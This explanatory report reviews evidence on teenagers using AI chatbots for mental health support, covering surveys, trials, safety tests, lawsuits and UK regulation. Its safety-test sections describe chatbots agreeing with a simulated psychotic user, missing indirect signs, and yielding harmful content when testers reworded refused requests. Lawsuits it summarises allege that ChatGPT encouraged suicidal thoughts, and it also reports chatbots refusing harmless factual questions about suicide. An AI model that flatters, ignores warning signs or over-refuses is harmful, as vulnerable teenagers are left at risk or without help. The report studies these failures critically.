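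The claim that chatbots partly fill a gap in support therefore goes somewhat beyond the data. To test it, researchers would need to know how much support each student wanted before using a chatbot. The 63.2% of users who wanted more help would represent an improvement if 80% had wanted more beforehand, but a deterioration if only 50% had. The 239 users who wanted nothing more may have been satisfied with help from their parents or therapist rather than ChatGPT.

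### Which users wanted more support?

Users who were more distressed or worse off were more likely to want additional help. The table lists the statistically significant results from the regression on 601 users. For each result, the last column shows the chance of wanting more support, with its confidence interval, for a user whose chance would otherwise have been 55%.

| Characteristic | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Chance of wanting more, if otherwise 55% |
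|---|---|---|---|
| Often went hungry | 3.25 | 1.06 to 12.28 | 80% (56% to 94%) |
| Sometimes went hungry | 2.60 | 1.31 to 5.51 | 76% (62% to 87%) |
| Ever self-harmed | 2.12 | 1.28 to 3.57 | 72% (61% to 81%) |
| Often lonely | 2.06 | 1.13 to 3.77 | 72% (58% to 82%) |
| Bullying once, twice or a few times in recent months | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.99 | 69% (58% to 79%) |
| Asian or Asian British | 1.80 | 1.09 to 2.99 | 69% (57% to 79%) |
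| Anxiety and depression symptoms (per standard deviation on the RCADS-25) | 1.30 | 1.05 to 1.64 | 61% (56% to 67%) |

The intervals are wide because their width depends mostly on the smallest group in the comparison, not on the total number of students. In a simple comparison of two groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the numbers in one group who did and did not want more support, and c and d are the same numbers in the other group. A very small number in any of the four places makes the whole sum large.

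Only 2% of OxWell students often went to bed hungry, so a few teenagers' answers can greatly change the odds ratio for hunger. In an invented example, if 30 of the 601 users often went to bed hungry, and 25 of them wanted more support compared with 355 of the other 571, the odds ratio would be about 3.0, with an interval from about 1.1 to 8. If three of the 30 had answered no instead of yes, the odds ratio would drop to 1.7, and if three had answered yes instead of no, it would rise to 8.5. The published interval is even wider, partly because the regression also adjusts for loneliness, self-harm and the other characteristics.

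The result for students who sometimes went hungry points the same way and is more reliable, because there were more of them. By a rough calculation from the intervals, though, none of the seven links would pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons. The overall pattern is more believable than any single ratio, because teenagers with more problems can be expected to want more help. The same would probably be true of students who had used a GP or a helpline, so the pattern isn't evidence of a particular weakness in chatbots.

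The result for Asian students may have more to do with access. In 2023, White and colleagues found that 22.2% of Asian students had received support from any of the 18 sources, compared with 29.5% of White students. The share was also low among Black students (20.8%) and students from the "other" ethnic group (21.3%). All three groups had higher odds of chatbot use than White students in 2025, which is what we would expect if people with less help used chatbots as a stopgap. But poor access can't be the whole explanation, because students of mixed ethnicity also used chatbots more than White students did, even though they had received the most support of any group in 2023 (31.7%).

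### Do long waits explain chatbot use?

At the end of July 2026, 75,739 under-18s in England with mental-health-related referrals had been waiting more than two years (104 weeks) for specialist help from community services, according to NHS England's *Mental Health, Learning Disability and Autism Overview Statistics, Quarter 1 2026-27*. In the previous three months, 64,924 children and young people had received help from these services.

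Access has also grown. Centre for Mental Health's *What the new mental health, learning disability and autism dashboard tells us* (2026) reports that 893,219 children used a mental health service in the year to July 2026, almost 100,000 more than in 2024. This count includes children seen by school-based Mental Health Support Teams, who may not have seen a CAMHS specialist.

Some teenagers surely ask ChatGPT for help during a two-year wait, but the NHS figures don't show who uses chatbots, and OxWell's published results don't show which chatbot users were on a waiting list. The NHS figures also describe the summer of 2026, more than a year after the students answered the survey.

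Other evidence suggests that waits only partly explain why teenagers turn to chatbots for mental health support. Surveys in the United States and Ontario, which have different health systems, found that about one young person in five had asked a chatbot for this kind of help. In the US, use among under-18s roughly doubled between early and late 2025. The spread of the technology explains that increase more easily than a sudden change in waiting times would. Many problems that teenagers take to a chatbot, such as an argument with a friend, would also never lead to a CAMHS referral.

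Waiting for care could still be a reason students use chatbots, even though 46.1% of users had received formal support. For example, a student whose GP has referred them to CAMHS may ask ChatGPT about panic attacks while waiting for the appointment. In OxWell, that student counts as having had formal help, because of the GP, and as using the chatbot to supplement it. Researchers could find out how common this is by asking chatbot users whether they were waiting for care when they first turned to AI, or by comparing use between areas with short and long waits.

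## Do general-purpose chatbots help or harm distressed teenagers?

Nobody has yet measured how months of using a chatbot such as ChatGPT affect distressed teenagers' mental health. OxWell can't show this either, because it measured symptoms only once and had no questions about what students had typed, what the chatbot had replied or whether it had ever harmed them.

Two other kinds of research, clinical trials and safety tests, come closer to answering this question. Researchers have measured real young people's symptoms in clinical trials, but most of these trials tested chatbots that few teenagers use. Safety tests have covered ChatGPT and its rivals, but with invented users.

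### Trials with young people

Orygen's *How effective is artificial intelligence (AI) in youth mental health interventions?* (2026) is a living review, updated as new studies appear. It covers 12 controlled trials found up to 30 April 2026, which tested 13 chatbots with 2,620 young people who had raised symptoms of depression, anxiety or loneliness. Their average age ranged from 14 to 23 across the trials. Half the trials took place in China and none in Britain.

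Most of these chatbots worked differently from ChatGPT. Orygen classed 11 of the 13 as mental health chatbots and two as general-purpose. Seven drew their replies from a library written by clinicians or researchers. Five combined approved therapeutic content with computer-generated wording, and one generated its replies freely, as ChatGPT does. At least one of the two general-purpose chatbots must therefore have had tighter constraints than the products teenagers normally use.

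Orygen concludes that chatbots may reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, but rates the evidence as low certainty. Young people who used a chatbot improved more than those who got nothing or were on a waiting list. It was unclear whether chatbots helped more than spending similar time on an activity without therapeutic content, so some of the benefit may come from getting attention and expecting to feel better. A few trials found chatbots about as good as alternatives such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with a human therapist, but there were only four such comparisons for depression and two for anxiety.

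*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, pooled depression results from ten studies with 1,301 participants. People who used a CBT chatbot finished with depression scores 0.40 standard deviations lower than the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, the average chatbot user finished with milder symptoms than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbots had no effect. Assuming a standard deviation of five points, the difference would be two points on the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

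For anxiety, the same meta-analysis found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations) in eight studies with 1,161 participants, and the interval excludes a benefit larger than 0.15. Orygen's finding on anxiety was more positive. Its review included any AI-based treatment for people aged 12 to 25, while the meta-analysis covered only CBT chatbots.

Any benefit may also be brief. Participants in Orygen's 12 trials used the chatbots for one to 12 weeks, and it is unclear whether the improvement lasted after they stopped.

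### Who and what the trials left out

Many of the trials excluded young people who had a diagnosis, severe symptoms or current treatment. Only two recruited patients, and it was unclear whether the chatbots helped them. This makes the results hard to apply to the chatbot users in OxWell, 46.1% of whom had used formal services in the past year.

The trials also provide little evidence about safety. Only five of the 12 reported whether participants came to harm. Three recorded no adverse events. The other two recorded events such as greater distress, suicidal thoughts or emergency department visits, but at similar rates in the chatbot and comparison groups. None of the 12 formally checked whether the chatbot's replies were safe.

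Trials of this size would miss rare harms anyway. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of *n* people suffers an event, the true risk could still be as high as 3 divided by *n*. If 1,000 participants used a chatbot without serious harm, the risk could be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 300 among 100,000 users.

There seems to be no later trial of a general-purpose chatbot with adolescents. The nearest is a pilot study of adults, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 185 people to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. This is the right design for the question, but with about 62 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss an effect of 0.40 standard deviations about two times in five.

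### Simulated teenagers in crisis

In safety tests, a researcher or another AI system plays a user in difficulty, and experts or software score the chatbot's replies. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 popular chatbots, ten general-purpose and 15 companions. One researcher played a teenager in three situations taken from medical teaching cases: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

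| Paediatricians' judgement of the replies | General-purpose chatbots (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |
| Empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Easy to understand | 96.7% | 71.1% |

General-purpose chatbots did far better on every measure. The researchers finished their analysis by July 2025, so they must have tested versions from before then, which were probably similar to those the OxWell students had been using.

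Even so, five of the 30 general-purpose conversations did not receive the top rating for appropriateness, and eight included no specific referral. With so few conversations, the true share that would receive the top rating could be from about 66% to 93%.

A referral may also achieve less than these scores imply. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the American helpline Crisis Text Line, cites interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None had called a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. Nobody has studied whether teenagers follow such advice.

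Chatbots can also give sensible advice without finding out what is wrong. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as teenagers and asked two chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. When a fictional teenager kept asking how to lose weight quickly, the chatbots replied sympathetically and explained why this was a bad idea at that age. But they gave lists of advice without asking for context that a doctor would want, such as whether the teenager had been skipping meals.

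### Missed warning signs

Teenagers often hint at a problem or reveal it bit by bit. Common Sense Media ran tests designed around this with psychiatrists at Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab, and describes them in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). The testing took four months, according to Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025). The tests covered ChatGPT running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI running Llama 4. The testers used teen accounts for all but Claude, which is for adults only.

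The chatbots had improved markedly at responding to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. They did much worse when testers spread the signs of an illness over several messages. Someone who says she has barely slept for a week, and later that she has a plan to transform the world economy, may be developing mania, but neither remark is alarming alone. All four chatbots missed such patterns, including signs of psychosis and eating disorders. They often offered a physical or lifestyle explanation, and their safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

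Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for mental health or emotional support at all. The tests are good evidence that chatbots can't be relied on to spot serious illness. They are weaker evidence that teenagers should avoid chatbots for all such support, because they did not measure the effect on real teenagers and the report's key findings include no failure rates. The tests also don't show that a teenager with a minor worry would be better off keeping it to herself.

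Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect hints of suicidal intent at least 20% of the time. In another study, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, testers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and got harmful content 44% of the time. When the chatbot refused, the testers often gave a different reason for asking. A determined teenager might do the same, but the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary request for comfort gets a harmful response.

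Chatbots can also be too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues report that many have refused to answer even harmless factual questions about suicide. In one study, only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content. *Debate*, an article on conversational AI and young people's mental health, argues that redirecting teenagers to a helpline or therapist may reduce a company's legal risk without meeting their immediate needs.

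### Long conversations and excessive agreement

The most detailed test so far is SIM-VAIL, which *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced to study how risk builds up during a conversation. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which replies that would comfort most people worsen a particular person's illness.

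Suppose a boy who is becoming psychotic tells a chatbot that his classmates are sending him coded messages. The chatbot replies that this must be frightening and that he is right to trust his instincts. Encouraged, he describes more of the messages. The chatbot responds supportively to this longer account too, and each sympathetic reply makes the belief seem more reasonable.

SIM-VAIL tests chatbots using two other AI models. One plays a vulnerable user, and the other scores the chatbot's replies for "concerning behavior" on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance or emotional closeness. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

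The nine models were GPT-4o and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1. Scores were highest when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. Users who wanted to depend on the chatbot, or to glorify an extreme state of mind, also received more concerning replies than those who wanted reassurance. Simulated users without a mental health problem received significantly fewer concerning replies.

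The researchers also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, scores averaged about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversation. The difference is small, but it shows that a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones.

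### How far to trust the simulations

Twenty-seven clinicians checked a sample of the SIM-VAIL scores. Their ratings correlated with the AI judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with each other's at 0.41. The AI judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but clinicians often disagreed about the same reply. Each model's average over its 90 conversations is much more reliable than any single score.

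The averages don't show how often real users get harmful replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the simulated users to try to provoke failures without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. The simulated users also weren't specifically teenagers. The researchers tested the underlying models without the extra instructions, safety filters and memory that companies add to their apps. Filters could make the apps safer, but memory could let a harmful pattern carry over from one day to the next.

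The study did not include Copilot, one of the three products named in the OxWell question. Matthew Nour, who supervised the work, works for Microsoft, which makes Copilot and paid for the clinicians' ratings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where two of the authors work, funded the simulations but did not run the experiments. The University of Oxford reports that the study has appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

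### Are newer models safer?

In SIM-VAIL, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. But Claude models played both the user and the judge. When GPT-5 took over those roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That was still lower than any other model's original score, but those original scores came from the Claude-run test, so the exact gap is uncertain.

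All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable results seem to have been published for the models of late 2026. The most recent evidence comes from researchers at Northeastern University in the United States, who tested eight popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Mello-Klein reports in *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* that responses to suicidal thoughts had improved, but that companies had not extended the same protection to most other conditions. The researchers easily got harmful information about drug use and disordered eating, even when the fictional user was a minor.

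Common Sense Media had found much the same in 2025, which suggests that companies have mainly fixed the failures that attracted the most attention. Existing tests may also be too easy to reveal the remaining failures. According to Zuromski and colleagues, the latest models score almost perfectly on existing suicide-safety benchmarks, but most research in this area uses single, explicit messages.

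OxWell's students answered the survey in spring 2025, before GPT-5 came out, so they would have used older models such as GPT-4o. Tests of later models may therefore understate the risks they faced, and results from 2025 may overstate the risks to a teenager who uses ChatGPT today.

Products designed for mental health don't reliably avoid these risks. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, which were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots.

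### Deaths and lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the case the first of its kind against the company. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, isolated him from people close to him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI called his death tragic but denied responsibility.

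Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). A San Francisco judge has since brought together many of the Californian cases, starting with 13, according to *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026).

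In October 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. One of the private lawsuits filed that week concerned the death of a 15-year-old boy from Lebanon. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

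England has had a case too. A 16-year-old from Hampshire died in May 2025, and an inquest heard that he had asked ChatGPT about suicide a few hours earlier, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for 'most successful' way*. An inquest establishes who died and when, where and how, but it can't decide whether a company is legally liable. Evidence that he asked also doesn't show whether he would have lived if he had been unable to.

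### Why these cases can't give a rate of harm

A presentation of Common Sense Media's November 2025 findings reports at least four teenage deaths "linked" to conversations with AI about mental health. To estimate from this count how often chatbots cause deaths, researchers would need to know how many distressed teenagers use them and how many of the teenagers who died would have died anyway. As more teenagers use chatbots, more of those who die by suicide will have talked to one beforehand, even if chatbots have no effect.

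The count of deaths could also be far too low. Most of the American users McBain and colleagues surveyed had told nobody they asked a chatbot for mental health advice, so some bereaved families may never find out that a relative had done so. The count also leaves out less visible harms, such as an eating disorder that went untreated for an extra year.

It also doesn't include anyone whom a chatbot helped. Imagine that 100 teenagers in some country would die by suicide in a year without chatbots, and that chatbots prevent 20 of those deaths but cause ten others. The total would fall to 90. The ten families would have good reason to sue, but nobody could identify the 20 teenagers who survived. The lawsuits alone therefore can't show whether chatbots increase or reduce suicide overall.

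Reports that chatbots have prevented suicides are also weak evidence. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of adult students who used a companion chatbot said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. This is a reason to take possible benefits seriously, but the study relied on adults' own accounts, had no comparison group, and did not involve a general-purpose chatbot.

### Weighing benefit against risk

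The practical case for chatbots is strong. A teenager can open ChatGPT at two in the morning, without an appointment, a referral or a conversation with a parent. Young advisers aged 18 to 25 told Orygen that AI let them share their problems without feeling like a burden on friends or family. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies of adolescents and young adults, lists the chance to discuss sensitive subjects anonymously, without fear of judgement, as a particular advantage of chatbots.

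A conversation that feels private may still be stored on a company's servers, and Orygen's advisers worried about who could see it. One adviser said that AI helped in the short term but didn't teach the skills a psychologist would. The best evidence that chatbots reduce symptoms is the modest improvement in depression, seen mainly with products built for mental health.

The evidence of risk includes tests of general-purpose chatbots by separate teams, which found that the chatbots miss indirect warning signs and that their replies get worse in long conversations. In other research that Zuromski and colleagues describe, chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal patients and scored kind-sounding ones too highly, even when specialists judged them clinically inappropriate.

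There is less evidence on whether chatbots make teenagers dependent or delay them in getting care. SIM-VAIL shows that chatbots may encourage a simulated user who wants to rely on them, but it does not measure how many real teenagers come to do so. A teenager who receives sympathetic replies could also believe she is getting enough help and put off seeing a doctor. Zuromski and colleagues consider this a serious possibility, but found no study that followed young people over time to check.

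Chatbots should also be compared with the help a teenager would otherwise get, which is often imperfect or missing. According to the same review, dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to manage intense emotions, reduces suicidal thoughts in young people, but there is little good evidence that most other psychological and social treatments do. A chatbot that misses warning signs may add little except risk for a teenager with a good therapist, but it might be the first to suggest seeing a doctor to one who has nobody to talk to.

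Whether a chatbot helps or harms a teenager therefore probably depends on the problem and on how the teenager uses it. A student who asks once how to calm down before an exam may get useful advice at little risk. The risk is much greater for someone with psychosis, mania or an eating disorder who talks to a chatbot for hours, and current evidence gives little reason to expect a benefit. General-purpose chatbots now usually respond appropriately to a teenager who says plainly that she is suicidal, but even rare failures could be fatal.

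OxWell doesn't show how many of its 662 users were in each of these situations. But they were more anxious and depressed than otherwise similar students, so it would be wrong to assume that most were only nervous about exams.

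## What are schools, clinicians, lawmakers and companies doing?

By December 2026, the UK government had decided to let under-18s keep using general-purpose chatbots, with compulsory breaks. It had also promised to act on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, but had not decided how. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share of children who already use chatbots for any purpose at eight in 10, compared with two-thirds of adults.

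### Asking about chatbots at school and in CAMHS

Okechukwu and colleagues advise clinicians, schools and policymakers to be aware that students who use chatbots for support are probably a more vulnerable group who may benefit from extra help. They also want chatbots to come up in wider conversations about how young people look for support, and they don't recommend telling students to stop using them.

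Chatbot use would be a poor way to find distressed students, though, because only 2.7% of students were users. Users' symptom scores were about 0.4 standard deviations higher than those of otherwise similar non-users. If scores follow a bell curve, about 27% of users would score as high as the top 16% of non-users, but users would still make up less than 5% of all students with scores that high. Even if the gap were twice as large, more than nine in ten of the most distressed students would be non-users.

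The question is more useful when a student is already talking to an adult about a problem. Few users seem to raise the subject themselves, since most of those in the November 2025 American survey had not told a trusted adult about it. The wording also matters, because a teenager who would say no to "Do you use AI for mental health support?" might say yes to "Do you ever talk to ChatGPT when you're upset?"

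*Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) argues that what patients tell a chatbot, and what they want from it, can help a clinician understand their relationships and unmet needs. The paper's safety checklist for users would also work as follow-up questions in a CAMHS appointment. A clinician could ask whether the patient has checked any diagnosis or medical advice with a reliable person, whether the chatbot has replaced conversations with friends or a therapist, and whether the patient feels anxious without it.

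Suppose a boy with panic attacks asks ChatGPT most nights whether his heart is failing. Each answer may be accurate and kind, but constantly seeking reassurance can keep anxiety going. His clinician can make the habit part of the treatment if they know about it, but they may never hear about it if they ask only whether he has been looking things up online.

At school, the adult is more likely to be a form tutor. If a girl tells her tutor that she has talked to ChatGPT about cutting herself, the tutor should treat this like any other disclosure of self-harm and inform the school's designated safeguarding lead (the member of staff responsible for child protection). Because many students are unsure what their parents would be told, tutors will probably get franker answers if they explain what they can keep private before asking about chatbots.

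Some staff may not know enough about chatbots to have this conversation. More than half of counsellors are over 50, according to a think piece from the Nuffield Foundation, which funds social research. The piece suggests that counsellors' understanding of AI may vary. Age is a weak guide to what someone knows about ChatGPT, but researchers in Kingston are now studying counsellors' knowledge directly.

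The government is mainly offering schools and families general education about AI. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), it promised curriculum changes and advice for parents on chatbots. The document also describes Keep SMART on AI, an outside initiative that planned to send schools materials on protecting personal data and when to speak to a safe adult. The government also said its forthcoming mental health strategy would set out how the NHS can use AI safely.

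### The law in December 2026

Several sets of rules apply to chatbots or soon will, and most of them are unfinished.

| Measure | What it applies to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Chatbots that search several websites, let users share content with each other or can produce pornography | Partly in force |
| Illegal-content rules for other chatbots | Chatbots that the Act misses | Consultation open until 26 January 2027 |
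| Medical device rules | Chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a condition | In force, but under review |
| Limits on sexualised chatbots | Under-18s | Announced in June 2026; regulations to follow |
| Compulsory breaks | Under-18s using chatbots, except business and customer service ones | Announced in July 2026; length and frequency undecided |
| Action on harmful mental health advice | Chatbots that may put children at risk | Promised in July 2026; form undecided |
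| Minimum age of 16 for social media accounts | Platforms with features such as infinite feeds | Before Parliament; planned for 26 May 2027 |

The Online Safety Act requires online services to protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from other harmful content. A House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

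Parliament designed the Act around services such as social media and search engines, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot works like one of these services or is part of one. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to the individual user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. Two chatbots could therefore give a suicidal teenager the same reply while the Act covers only the one that searches the web.

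The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that, despite the exception, the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, although the Nuffield Foundation writes that legislation regulating general chatbots "simply does not exist".

Ministers want to use a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to close the remaining gap in the law on illegal content from AI chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on 8 December, with regulations to follow in 2027. Companies would have to assess the risk of their chatbots producing illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine companies that didn't up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

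It is less clear how much this would protect a distressed teenager. The government's examples of illegal content include material that encourages suicide and self-harm, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood argues in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* that chatbots can produce such material without breaking the law. Either way, advice that is merely bad would usually be legal. For example, if a 15-year-old with signs of mania asks why she no longer needs sleep, a chatbot that suggests a better bedtime routine has missed a serious illness but has not produced anything illegal.

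For chatbots already under the Act, the duties to children also cover harmful but legal content, such as instructions for an eating disorder. These rules target harmful material, but many failures in the safety tests were omissions. If a chatbot never asks whether a girl has been skipping meals, a content filter may have nothing to catch.

At a House of Lords hearing on 3 November, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect. The finding covers online services in general, so the results for chatbots could be better or worse.

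### When does a chatbot count as a medical device?

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including some software. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it can act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition if they endanger public health.

Whether the MHRA regulates a chatbot therefore depends heavily on what the company claims it does. An app marketed as a treatment for teenage depression falls within the MHRA's remit. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker makes no such claim may fall outside it, even if it has the same conversation with many more teenagers. This could discourage companies from developing and testing chatbots for mental health, because doing so openly brings more regulation.

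The Nuffield Foundation wants equal scrutiny for any product that people can use as therapeutic support. That would remove companies' incentive to avoid making medical claims. But people can use almost any chatbot this way, so regulators would need a narrower test. They could, for example, apply stricter rules once a company knows that many users seek mental health support from its chatbot. The MHRA was due to respond by the end of 2026 to recommendations on how to regulate AI in healthcare.

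### What came out of the 2026 consultation?

The government consulted the public on children's online lives between March and May 2026 and received more than 116,000 responses. Among 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version, 68% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. People chose whether to respond, so these figures may not represent all young people.

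The compulsory breaks are a response to worries about excessive use and emotional attachment. The safety tests also found that chatbots' replies tend to get worse as a conversation goes on. Breaks could reduce that risk, but only if the student starts a new conversation afterwards. If the student continues the old one, or the chatbot remembers it, the replies might be much the same as before.

Breaks would also make little difference to occasional users, who probably outnumber heavy ones. A break could harm a student in crisis at night if the chatbot simply stopped replying. The government has said that experts will advise on the length and frequency of breaks. They will also need to decide what a chatbot should do when a break falls during a conversation about suicide.

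Ministers have not ruled out banning children from certain chatbots if other measures on mental health advice fail. Their plans for sexual content are firmer. Under-18s will lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexual content, and other chatbots will have to remove sexual role-play features from children's accounts.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) lists the platforms that the government expects the social media rules to cover, including Snapchat, Instagram, TikTok and X. No standalone general-purpose chatbot is on the list, but under-16s who lose their Snapchat accounts would presumably also lose access to its chatbot, My AI. Both Houses of Parliament must still approve the regulations, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026).

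Some teenagers may turn to chatbots instead. In OxWell, 12% of students had used social media for mental health support, more than four times as many as had used AI. If the same rates hold for under-16s and one in ten of those who used social media for support switched to a chatbot, the share using chatbots for support would rise from 2.7% to at most 3.9%. Wellcome, a health research charity, plans to fund studies of the ban's effect on the mental health of tens of thousands of teenagers. Researchers could detect such a shift if they also asked about chatbot use.

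### What are the companies doing?

Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, while OpenAI, Google and Meta let teenagers use their chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Parents can link their account to their child's, block use at certain hours and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from users' behaviour whether they were under 18, so that it could apply its teenage settings even to those who had given a false age. In November 2025 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

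Age limits that rely on a stated date of birth are easy to evade. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites research by Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted bypassing an online age check. The most common methods were entering a false birthdate (13% of 9- to 16-year-olds) and borrowing someone else's account (9%). Estimating age from behaviour should catch some of these children, but it will also put some adults and teenagers in the wrong age group.

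Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the chatbot and the teenager agrees to link accounts, yet many teenagers keep these conversations secret. A student who chose ChatGPT because she didn't want her parents to know might open another account or say nothing if she thought they could be alerted. An alert could also make things worse for a student whose parents are part of the problem.

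Alerts will also often be wrong, because crises are rare. If ten of 10,000 teenagers were in serious danger in a given week, a system that detected nine of them and wrongly flagged just 1% of the others would send about 109 alerts, only nine of them correct. Parents might still prefer a hundred false alarms to a missed crisis, but some teenagers would learn not to mention dark thoughts. Companies could reduce the problem by having trained staff check each case first, though this would mean some delay and loss of privacy.

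These systems would have to work at a very large scale. Refoua and colleagues cite company data showing that more than a million people a week use ChatGPT to share suicidal thoughts or seek help with them.

The safety tests provide little evidence about these safeguards. Even those that Common Sense Media ran on teen accounts mainly examined the chatbots' replies rather than whether companies estimate age correctly or whether alerts reach parents in time.

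### Restrict access or make chatbots safer?

Common Sense Media wants teenagers to stop using chatbots for mental health support. Others would keep access and improve the chatbots. The Jed Foundation argues that AI should ideally lead young people to the right care. It reports that this often doesn't happen, since about one in three young people who had used AI for their mental health said it had not prompted them to seek professional care.

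Supporters and opponents of restricting chatbots can both cite the OxWell finding that vulnerable students were more likely to use them. Supporters can argue that chatbots attract the teenagers whom a bad reply could hurt most. Opponents can reply that these teenagers would lose the most if chatbots were banned and nothing replaced them.

The ratings are modest evidence for keeping access. More than four users called the chatbot helpful for every one who called it unhelpful, and a ban would take away something those users found helpful. But students can like advice that is wrong or that keeps them from better help. Supporters of restriction can also point out that 92.1% of users had another source of support, so most would still have some support without the chatbot.

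A ban could cut off the 52 students with no other support from the only place where they had sought help. But there may be nobody else to notice if a chatbot gives them dangerous advice. The Jed Foundation found that young Americans who relied on AI alone were more likely to report neutral or negative experiences than those who also had professional support. They may have had worse problems to begin with, so relying on AI alone may not have caused the difference. About a third of the American users relied on AI alone, compared with 7.9% in OxWell, so a ban might harm young Americans more than English students.

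Banning under-18s from general-purpose chatbots would also take away a tool that many use for homework. A narrower rule could make chatbots refuse to discuss mental health with teenagers, but they can refuse only when they detect the topic. They would turn away a student who says plainly that she is suicidal, which is the situation they now handle best, but keep talking to one who only hints at a serious illness.

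Safer design faces the same difficulty, since a chatbot that misses the signs of mania can't direct the user to a doctor. But safer design preserves the good replies to students who ask openly, so a general ban on chatbots discussing mental health is hard to justify on current evidence. Restrictions are easier to justify for sexualised companions and very long conversations, where the risks are greater and teenagers would lose less if access were restricted.
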